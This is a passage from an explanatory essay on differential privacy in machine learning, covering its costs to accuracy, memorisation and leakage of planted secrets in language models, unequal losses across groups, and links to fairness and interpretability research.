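LLaMA lost more than 30 points, while two of the Gemma models lost about 8. Nearly all of each model's loss came from moving from no privacy to ε = 8. Tightening the privacy budget from 8 to 3 added at most about 2 points to the loss, so a company that has accepted the first loss has little reason to choose the weaker guarantee.

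In another comparison, Noor and colleagues kept all the training settings the same and added clipping and noise one at a time. Clipping alone hardly changed LLaMA's accuracy on MultiNLI (80.7 per cent, against 78.8 without it), but adding the noise for ε = 5 lowered it to 47.4 per cent. The pattern was similar for the other models, so the noise caused the loss of accuracy.

These losses may be larger than privacy requires. The batches contained only 64 examples, and earlier work found that DP-SGD does better with large batches and may need quite different settings from ordinary training. At ε = 5, Gemma-3-1B reached 58.0 per cent with the shared settings and 72.4 per cent with settings chosen for it, but LLaMA scored about 47 per cent either way.

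To test whether the models leaked secrets, Noor and colleagues planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether it produced the secret. After ordinary training with the shared settings, LLaMA revealed 16 per cent of the secrets repeated 5 times, 64 per cent of those repeated 10 times and all of those repeated 50 times. Clipping alone delayed the leak, but LLaMA still revealed every secret repeated 50 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any secret, even with ten random attempts at each.

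DP-SGD evidently protected the repeated secrets better than its formal guarantee required, at least against the attacks tried here. The guarantee covers one example at a time, so the privacy budget for a secret that appears k times is kε. For 50 copies at ε = 5, the budget is 250, which is too large to rule out any leak.

Private pre-training doesn't protect the data used for fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without privacy, it revealed 46 per cent of the secrets repeated 50 times. With settings chosen for accuracy, it revealed 96 per cent of those repeated only 10 times.

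### Invented facts

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that when private models haven't learned a fact, they tend to make something up rather than leave it out. Omissions might have been an acceptable tradeoff for privacy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data. They then gave it article titles and had it write the articles. They used another language model to split each article into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia.

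| Training | Correct claims, articles on AI | Correct claims, articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, not private | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The differences are modest, but ordinary fine-tuning also produced only a modest gain, and private training removed most of it. On AI topics, the model with ε = 8 was no more accurate than before it was trained on the articles. People who checked a sample of articles found the same trend. In the better articles, they found support in the source for 54 per cent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 per cent of the claims made by the model with ε = 16.

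Private training also made the models spread their probability over more candidates for the next word. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that some of this probability goes to false statements. They warn that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, may hide the problem. On the science articles, the private model often had better perplexity but got more facts wrong. Perplexity alone is therefore an incomplete proxy for how private training affects a model, because it leaves out factual accuracy.

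Ramesh and colleagues also found that VaultGemma made more false claims than ordinary Gemma models. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 reached 39.1 per cent, even though it came out before the articles were written.

In a final experiment, the researchers taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared only once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. They conclude that models fine-tuned on sensitive data with a meaningful privacy guarantee are unlikely to learn new facts. But the data contained only 30 facts, in 580 sentences per pass, and noise badly affects small datasets, as the private average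 shows. VaultGemma learned enough to answer 11 per cent of the TriviaQA questions with an ε of only 2, so the threshold in this experiment doesn't apply to models trained on much more data.

### Does accuracy require memorisation?

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason to expect a cost in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). By his definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it predicts the label correctly when the example is in the training data, but probably wouldn't otherwise. The degree of memorisation is the difference between two probabilities:

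P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

Feldman argues that many real datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example, which together make up a substantial share of the data. If a kind appears only once in training, a model can get later examples of that kind right only by memorising the one it saw.

Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 photographs in two classes. Common kinds make up 80 per cent of all photographs, and the rest are spread evenly over 2,000 rare kinds, each belonging to one of the two classes. On average, about 736 rare kinds will appear exactly once in training and another 736 not at all. If the model guesses on the kinds missing from training but gets everything else right, its error rate on new photographs is 3.7 per cent. If it also guesses on the kinds that appeared once, because it does not memorise them, the error rate doubles to 7.4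 per cent.

A learner can't memorise only the useful examples. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a single example of a rare kind looks statistically just like a mislabelled one during training. Memorising both helps if mislabelled examples are uncommon, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it can make the model worse if they are frequent. This survey also considers it unclear how well typical datasets fit the theory that memorising rare examples improves prediction. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features.

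Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. If a model trained without an example would guess at random between two classes, training on that example with privacy budget ε can raise its probability of being right to at most 1 − 0.5 × e^(−ε). That is 55 per cent for ε = 0.1, 82 per cent for ε = 1 and 93 per cent for ε = 2. At small budgets, this limits accuracy on kinds of example that appear only once, whatever the training method. More data helps with any particular rare kind because it will appear more often, but a long tail always contains rarer ones.

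At ε = 8 the limit is 99.98 per cent, so differential privacy hardly restricts memorisation. LLaMA's loss of 31 points at that budget must therefore have another cause, most likely the amount of noise relative to the small batches. MultiNLI also doesn't depend mainly on rare facts. Feldman's argument fits VaultGemma's results better, since that model trailed Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, where many answers may appear in only a few documents.

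### Privacy as a guard against overfitting

Theory also gives a reason to expect privacy to help. An overfitted model depends too much on its training examples, and differential privacy limits how much it can depend on any one of them. Wu and colleagues show that differential privacy implies a strong form of stability, a property used to prove that models work on new data. Under pure ε-differential privacy (δ = 0), the average loss on new examples from the same distribution is at most e^ε times the average training loss. If the training loss is 0.05, this upper bound is about 0.055 for ε = 0.1 and 0.14 for ε = 1.

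The experiments consistently show that privacy reduces overfitting. In the warfarin study, small privacy budgets removed the attack's advantage on patients in the training data. In the fine-tuning study, DP-SGD at ε = 5 nearly eliminated the difference in loss between planted secrets and similar ones that the models had not seen.

But a model can do equally badly on training examples and new ones, and in these studies the private models were less accurate overall. Developers can also limit overfitting without adding noise, such as by stopping training early. The argument that privacy improves accuracy is therefore strongest when data are plentiful and rare examples matter little, though an ordinary model would also overfit less in that situation.

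*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) calculates the privacy of each person in a dataset separately. People whose data the model can predict well from everyone else's get stronger privacy than the general guarantee provides. People with unusual data get less of this extra protection, and a model may also need to memorise their data to make accurate predictions for them. This is one reason why protecting privacy can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

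### What a given ε promises a person

If a model is trained with ε = 1, including a patient's record makes no outcome more than 2.7 times as likely as it would have been without the record, whatever anyone later does with the model and whatever else they know. If an insurer would have had a 1 per cent chance of rejecting her without her record in the model, the chance with it is at most 2.7 per cent. With ε = 5, the guarantee allows that chance to rise above 99 per cent.

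The warfarin attack showed that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover what a model reveals about people in general, so it would be misleading to tell a warfarin patient that a private model keeps her genes secret.

The guarantee also applies to a record, not necessarily to a person. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the team sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. For someone whose details are in seven sequences, a budget of 2 becomes 14, which allows a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. Budgets also add up when several models are trained on the same record.

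Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, argue that the privacy parameter ε has no intrinsic meaning and generally can't be compared across different versions of differential privacy. They propose measuring protection by how well attacks succeed. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, was of little use for language models because it relies on overfitting. Attacks that try to reconstruct the training text from the gradients gave more consistent results.

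ε is only an upper limit on leakage, so a large value doesn't mean that a model leaks. Noor and colleagues saw no difference in leakage between ε values of 3, 5 and 8. But at 8 the guarantee excludes very little, so users have to rely on the fact that the tested attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed later. An ε of 0.1 tightly limits leakage even from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

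## Trade-offs that involve fairness and explanation

Comparing models only by privacy budget and average accuracy can hide a loss that falls mainly on one group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept only 500 eights in the training set and about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary network recognised 97 per cent of the eights and 99 per cent of the other digits. A network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 recognised 77 per cent of the eights and 98 per cent of the others.

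If eights are as rare in use as they were in training (under 1 per cent of all digits), privacy protection lowers overall accuracy by only about 1.2 points, even though the network now misreads 23 eights in 100 instead of 3.

### Who loses accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in more realistic tasks. They trained a classifier to tell men from women using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces, though these came from a different collection, so skin colour was not the only difference. They also trained models to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To make the task easier, they added emojis that revealed the answer for about nine tweets in ten, using different emojis for each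 dialect. The private models classified the larger group's tweets almost perfectly but did much worse on the smaller group's, so they apparently failed to learn even an obvious cue when it was rare.

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and then adds noise. On the digit images, either step alone left accuracy on the eights at 93 per cent, but together they lowered it to 77 per cent. With both steps, the average gradient for the eights still had a length of about 110 after 60 passes through the data, compared with about 11 for common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 leaves less than 1 per cent of a gradient of length 110, but 9 per cent of one of length 11. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three eights, too few for their clipped gradients to stand out from the noise.

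Small groups don't always lose the most accuracy when a model is trained with differential privacy. Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* and added two sets of census records, Adult and Dutch, in which the task is to predict a person's income class.

| Data and group | Size of group | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
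|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, twos | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, eights | 500 | 92.9% | 24.8% |
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% |

In the Adult dataset, men outnumber women two to one, yet they lost more accuracy under private training. In the Dutch dataset, the groups are the same size and the ordinary model was more accurate for men, but men lost about three times as much accuracy as women. Accuracy on the eights was also far lower in Xu and colleagues' experiment than in the earlier one, at a similar privacy budget (ε), so ε alone doesn't determine how unequal the losses are. Xu and colleagues used a lower learning rate, which may be part of the reason.

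The Adult result may have arisen because the private model predicted the lower income class for nearly everyone. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset are in that class, so a model that always predicted it would match the private model's overall accuracy of 75.1 per cent. Such a model would also make more mistakes about men than about women, because a larger share of the men have high incomes.

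Xu and colleagues attribute the unequal losses to the length of the gradients. For a group with n examples in a batch, a clipping limit C and a budget of ε for one step, they show that the expected error in the group's average gradient is at most

C/(nε) + (1/n) × Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)

The first term comes from the noise and the second from clipping. With C = 1 and ε = 1, the limit is 1.01 for a group of 90 examples with gradients of length 2. It is 1.1 for a group of 10 with the same gradients, and 4.1 for a group of 10 with gradients of length 5. Group size therefore matters less here than gradient length, although rare examples often have long gradients because the model learns them slowly. In both census datasets, men had the longer gradients.

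Their remedy gives each group its own clipping limit, which is higher if more of the group's gradients are long. The noise has to match the highest limit, so groups with lower limits get stronger privacy than they otherwise would. The method thus evens out the loss of accuracy by making privacy unequal. It aims for equal losses, not equal accuracy, so if men and women in the Adult dataset each lost 5 points of accuracy, the model would still be 15 points less accurate for men.

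Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, proved an upper limit on each group's loss for a simple image network. The part of the limit that comes from the privacy noise is proportional to

σ × (u + s) / (C × p × u)

Here σ is the amount of noise, u is the strength of the feature that identifies the group's images, s is the typical size of the irrelevant detail in an image, C is the clipping limit and p is the group's share of the training data. A weak feature, clipping and a small share of the data can therefore all raise a group's loss. In one of the paper's simulations, s was 2. The largest group had 44 per cent of the data and a feature of strength 4, while the smallest had 11 per cent and a feature of strength 0.5. The privacy term is about 13 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Its smaller share accounts for a factor of 4, and its weaker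 feature accounts for the rest. In the simulation, groups with stronger features had lower losses, and the gaps between groups widened as the noise increased.

This theory could fit the census results, since a large group may still have weak features, but nobody has measured how strong the features in those datasets are. Xu and Chen tried to vary feature strength in real images by adding wide borders and shrinking the bordered images to the original size. Accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 86 per cent, but a shrunken digit is harder for any model to classify. Xu and Chen also acknowledge that larger networks may learn in more complex ways.

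### Exact fairness and pure privacy

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues surveyed the connections between fairness, interpretability and privacy in *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023). They report a proof that an algorithm can't guarantee both pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and fairness between groups, for example by accepting the same share of qualified applicants from each, unless it produces a useless classifier:

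1. Changing one record divides the probability of producing a given classifier by at most e^ε, so it can't reduce that probability to zero.
2. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other. If training can produce a classifier from one dataset, it can therefore produce it from all of them.
3. Unless a classifier gives everyone the same answer, it treats the groups unequally on some dataset.
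4. An algorithm that never produces an unfair classifier can therefore only produce classifiers that give everyone the same answer.

The proof depends on the word "never". If two datasets differ in 1,000 records and ε is 1, the second step guarantees only that the probability is at least e^(−1000) times what it was, a factor too small to matter in practice. Algorithms can be private and approximately fair with high probability. Ferry and colleagues also describe an upper bound on how much fairness a model loses to privacy, which shrinks as the training set grows.

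### When hiding a fact increases discrimination

Doshi-Velez and Kim cite an essay by the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz for the conflict between privacy and non-discrimination, but the essay is about a different kind of privacy. It first appeared as a working paper, *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (2007). The published version (Strahilevitz, 2008) argues that decision-makers rely less on information about groups when they have more information about individuals.

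Suppose 30 per cent of applicants from group A and 10 per cent from group B have criminal records, and an employer wants to avoid hiring people with records. If the employer can see the records, applicants without one have the same chance of being hired in either group. If the records are hidden, the employer may assume that each applicant from A has a 30 per cent chance of having one and each applicant from B a 10 per cent chance. Hiding the records then helps applicants who have one but harms applicants from A who don't.

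"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. To test their effects, Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men, with race and criminal record assigned at random, to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Employers who asked about records called back 8.2 per cent of applicants with a record and 13.4 per cent of those without, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*. Among companies that later removed the question, the callback rate was initially about 0.8 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. After the laws took effect, the gap was more than four times as large, according to the University of Michigan Institute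 for Social Research's summary, *Starr and Agan find that 'ban the box' laws may increase employment discrimination*.

This is what we would expect from Strahilevitz's argument, but employers don't seem to have been estimating the risk carefully. Callbacks did not depend on whether an applicant had finished high school or had a GED, an alternative certificate. J-PAL points out that a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, so employers trying only to guess who had a record should have paid more attention to the GED. Stereotypes probably mattered, then, as well as missing information.

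Callback rates don't measure employment, and studies of employment have reached conflicting results. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* reports that Jennifer Doleac found lower employment among Black and Hispanic men without degrees after ban-the-box laws, while Shoag and Veuger found that the laws helped low-skilled African American workers. In a research brief, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr conclude that the policy on its own is counterproductive for racial equality. They suggest combining it with measures such as tax credits for hiring people with records.

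Hiding information can also prevent discrimination. An employer who never sees a genetic test can't reject someone because of it, provided nothing else reveals the result. Hiding a fact risks causing discrimination when it would have distinguished between members of a group and people can still see who belongs to that group. Strahilevitz likewise recognises that publishing private information is sometimes a poor way to reduce discrimination.

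Differential privacy protects only the training records, so none of this is evidence about it. An employer could use a privately trained model and still require every applicant to disclose a criminal record. The cryptographer Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, and the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan make a related point about online profiling in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* (2013). They argue that neither giving people control over their data nor making data practices more transparent solves the problem of unfair classification.

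### What explanations cost

Explanations can reveal training data. Influence functions identify influential training examples, and a training example often strongly influences its own prediction. Anyone who submits a record and gets the same record back therefore learns that it was in the training data. Ferry and colleagues describe an attack that recovered most of a training set in this way when the records had many features.

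An attacker can also use attributions, though less directly, to infer whether an example was in the training data. A model is usually confident about its training examples, so small changes to one of them hardly affect the output. Gradient-based attributions therefore tend to give its features similar scores, while the scores for new examples usually vary more. Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, have resisted this attack better, perhaps because the altered copies look unlike real data. Unusual examples from minority groups were at greater risk than examples from the majority.

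Gradients can also reveal the model. In a linear model with 1,000 features, a single gradient contains every weight, whereas someone who saw only the numerical outputs would need about 1,000 queries to work out the weights.

Differential privacy prevents some of these leaks. A private model's guarantee also covers any explanation calculated from the model without going back to the training data, so LIME uses no additional privacy budget. Influence functions go back to the data, so they need their own noise. However, the guarantee doesn't protect the inputs that users submit, and Ferry and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct those inputs from explanations.

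Adding noise to explanations makes them less useful, particularly for small groups. Suppose an auditor calculates each group's average score with ε = 0.1. As in the earlier example of a private average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0014 for a group of 10,000 people and 0.14 for a group of 100. A difference of 0.05 would be easy to see in the large group but impossible in the small one. Ferry and colleagues report a study in which the noise made it harder to discover features that were proxies for membership of a minority group.

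It was less clear whether private training also makes the model itself harder to explain. In 2023, Ferry and colleagues quoted researchers who called its effect on transparency unknown. A private model may have learned a cruder rule, but that does not make a correct description of the rule a worse explanation.

### Accuracy against interpretability

Using a model that people can read avoids the need for a separate explanation method, but many people assume that such models are less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts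 an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences; and
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

Fewer factors also mean fewer chances for clerical mistakes. If each of the 130 entries on a form has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, and the errors are independent, 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

One counterexample refutes the claim that the trade-off is necessary, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is rare. COMPAS is also a weak comparison, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin considers it secret rather than complicated. Her observation that standard machine learning methods predict reoffending no better than interpretable ones is stronger evidence. Her main claim is that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such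 as age or blood pressure. The additive model for pneumonia patients fits this pattern.

Rudin's method of building such models does allow for a trade-off. It looks for the model that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the method drops a rule unless it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. If no rule gives a smaller reduction, favoring simplicity doesn't reduce accuracy. Otherwise, λ determines how much accuracy the method will give up to remove a rule.

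On Fazelpour's account, there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy only if no model whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best is interpretable. In these terms, Rudin claims that there is usually an interpretable model within that tolerance, at least for structured data. Whether there is a trade-off also depends on the tolerance. If the best model is right 68.0 per cent of the time and the best interpretable one 67.5 per cent, someone who accepts a difference of one percentage point faces no trade-off, but someone who accepts only a tenth of a point does.

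Simplicity may also reduce fairness. Ferry and colleagues describe a theoretical result about models that divide people into cells and give everyone in a cell the same score. Merging cells makes such a model simpler. The result shows that whenever the merging ignores group membership, a more complex model exists that is both more accurate and fairer, except in trivial cases. It doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter.

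### From properties of models to values

Fazelpour argues that a trade-off between properties of models should not be read as a conflict between the values those properties represent. One reason is that the properties may be poor measures of those values. For example, some American health systems used patients' past medical costs to predict their need for care, but costs were a particularly unreliable measure of need for Black patients. Making such a model fairer may reduce its accuracy at predicting costs, but a better measure of need could improve both fairness and accuracy at predicting need, which is what the hospital cares about.

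Another reason is that people often use a model as one source of advice. Suppose model X is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor can't tell when it is wrong, while model Y is right in 88 but the doctor can follow its reasoning and correct half of its errors. The doctor will be right in 90 cases with X and 94 with Y, as long as she doesn't overrule correct answers. A less accurate model can therefore lead to better decisions if people can follow its reasoning.

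A lender that approves more loans for a disadvantaged group may look fairer at first, but if many borrowers can't repay, their credit scores will fall and the gap between groups may widen.

Fazelpour's argument is a reason to investigate the consequences of a trade-off, not to assume they are harmless, and Fazelpour accepts that a wider view often reveals new conflicts. The warfarin study investigated those consequences and found that its less accurate private models harmed simulated patients. In that case, the conflict between the models' properties corresponded to a conflict between values.

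### Can an explanation reveal a trade-off?

Doshi-Velez and Kim claim that explanations are one way to "ensure that effects of gaps in problem formalization are visible to us". For trade-offs, this claim depends on four premises:

1. A trade-off leaves a gap in the formal problem.
2. The gap affects the model that people end up with.
3. An explanation of that model shows the effect.
4. People recognise the effect when they see it.

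Neither objective determines how much weight the other should get, and a different weight can change the model's choice. The claim that an explanation shows this effect is the weak point of the argument.

A trade-off is a relation between models. In the earlier example, model C had 91 per cent average accuracy and 90 per cent in the worst group. It was on the Pareto front because neither A nor B was better on both measures. If someone trained a new model with 95 per cent average accuracy and 92 per cent in the worst group, C would no longer be on the front, but every explanation of C would stay the same. An explanation of C alone therefore can't show whether a better compromise exists or how much fairness would fall if accuracy rose.

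The same problem arises with the handwritten digits. An attribution might show which strokes led the private network to read an eight as a three, but it would not show that an ordinarily trained network would have read this eight correctly, or that accuracy fell by 20 points on eights and by one point on other digits.

An explanation can reveal that a model uses something it shouldn't. Rudin's three rules, for example, show that the model treats young men differently from young women. A faithful explanation could also reveal that a hiring model without access to criminal records uses postcodes as a substitute. That would be a good reason to look for a trade-off, but measuring it would require comparing the model with one that has access to the records or ignores postcodes.

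Even then, people may not recognise what they see, as the X-ray study showed. Explanations can also mislead them. ProPublica built a simpler model to approximate COMPAS and concluded from it that the score depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Ferry and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a company produces explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

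Reporting errors by group is a more direct way to find unequal losses in accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discovered the loss for eights this way, but the method requires group labels and enough examples. The test set for their face classifier had about 83 darker-skinned faces. At 80 per cent accuracy, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, so a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. Collecting labels such as race also affects people's privacy, although Ferry and colleagues note that auditors can use labels with noise added to protect privacy, if they account for the noise in their calculations.

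Comparing several models shows what is lost with each choice. A hospital could train models at several privacy budgets and report the accuracy for each group. For interpretability, Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box model to report the accuracy of interpretable models too. Fazelpour points out that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in fairness and interpretability, so comparing them may reveal a fairer or more interpretable model with almost no loss of accuracy, though only among models that somebody has trained.

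Comparing models can also use up privacy. If a hospital trains models on the same records with privacy budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and publishes all of them, the total budget can be as high as 15. An ordinary model trained for comparison has no privacy guarantee. The hospital could avoid this loss of privacy by comparing models on public data, but the trade-off might be different for its own patients.
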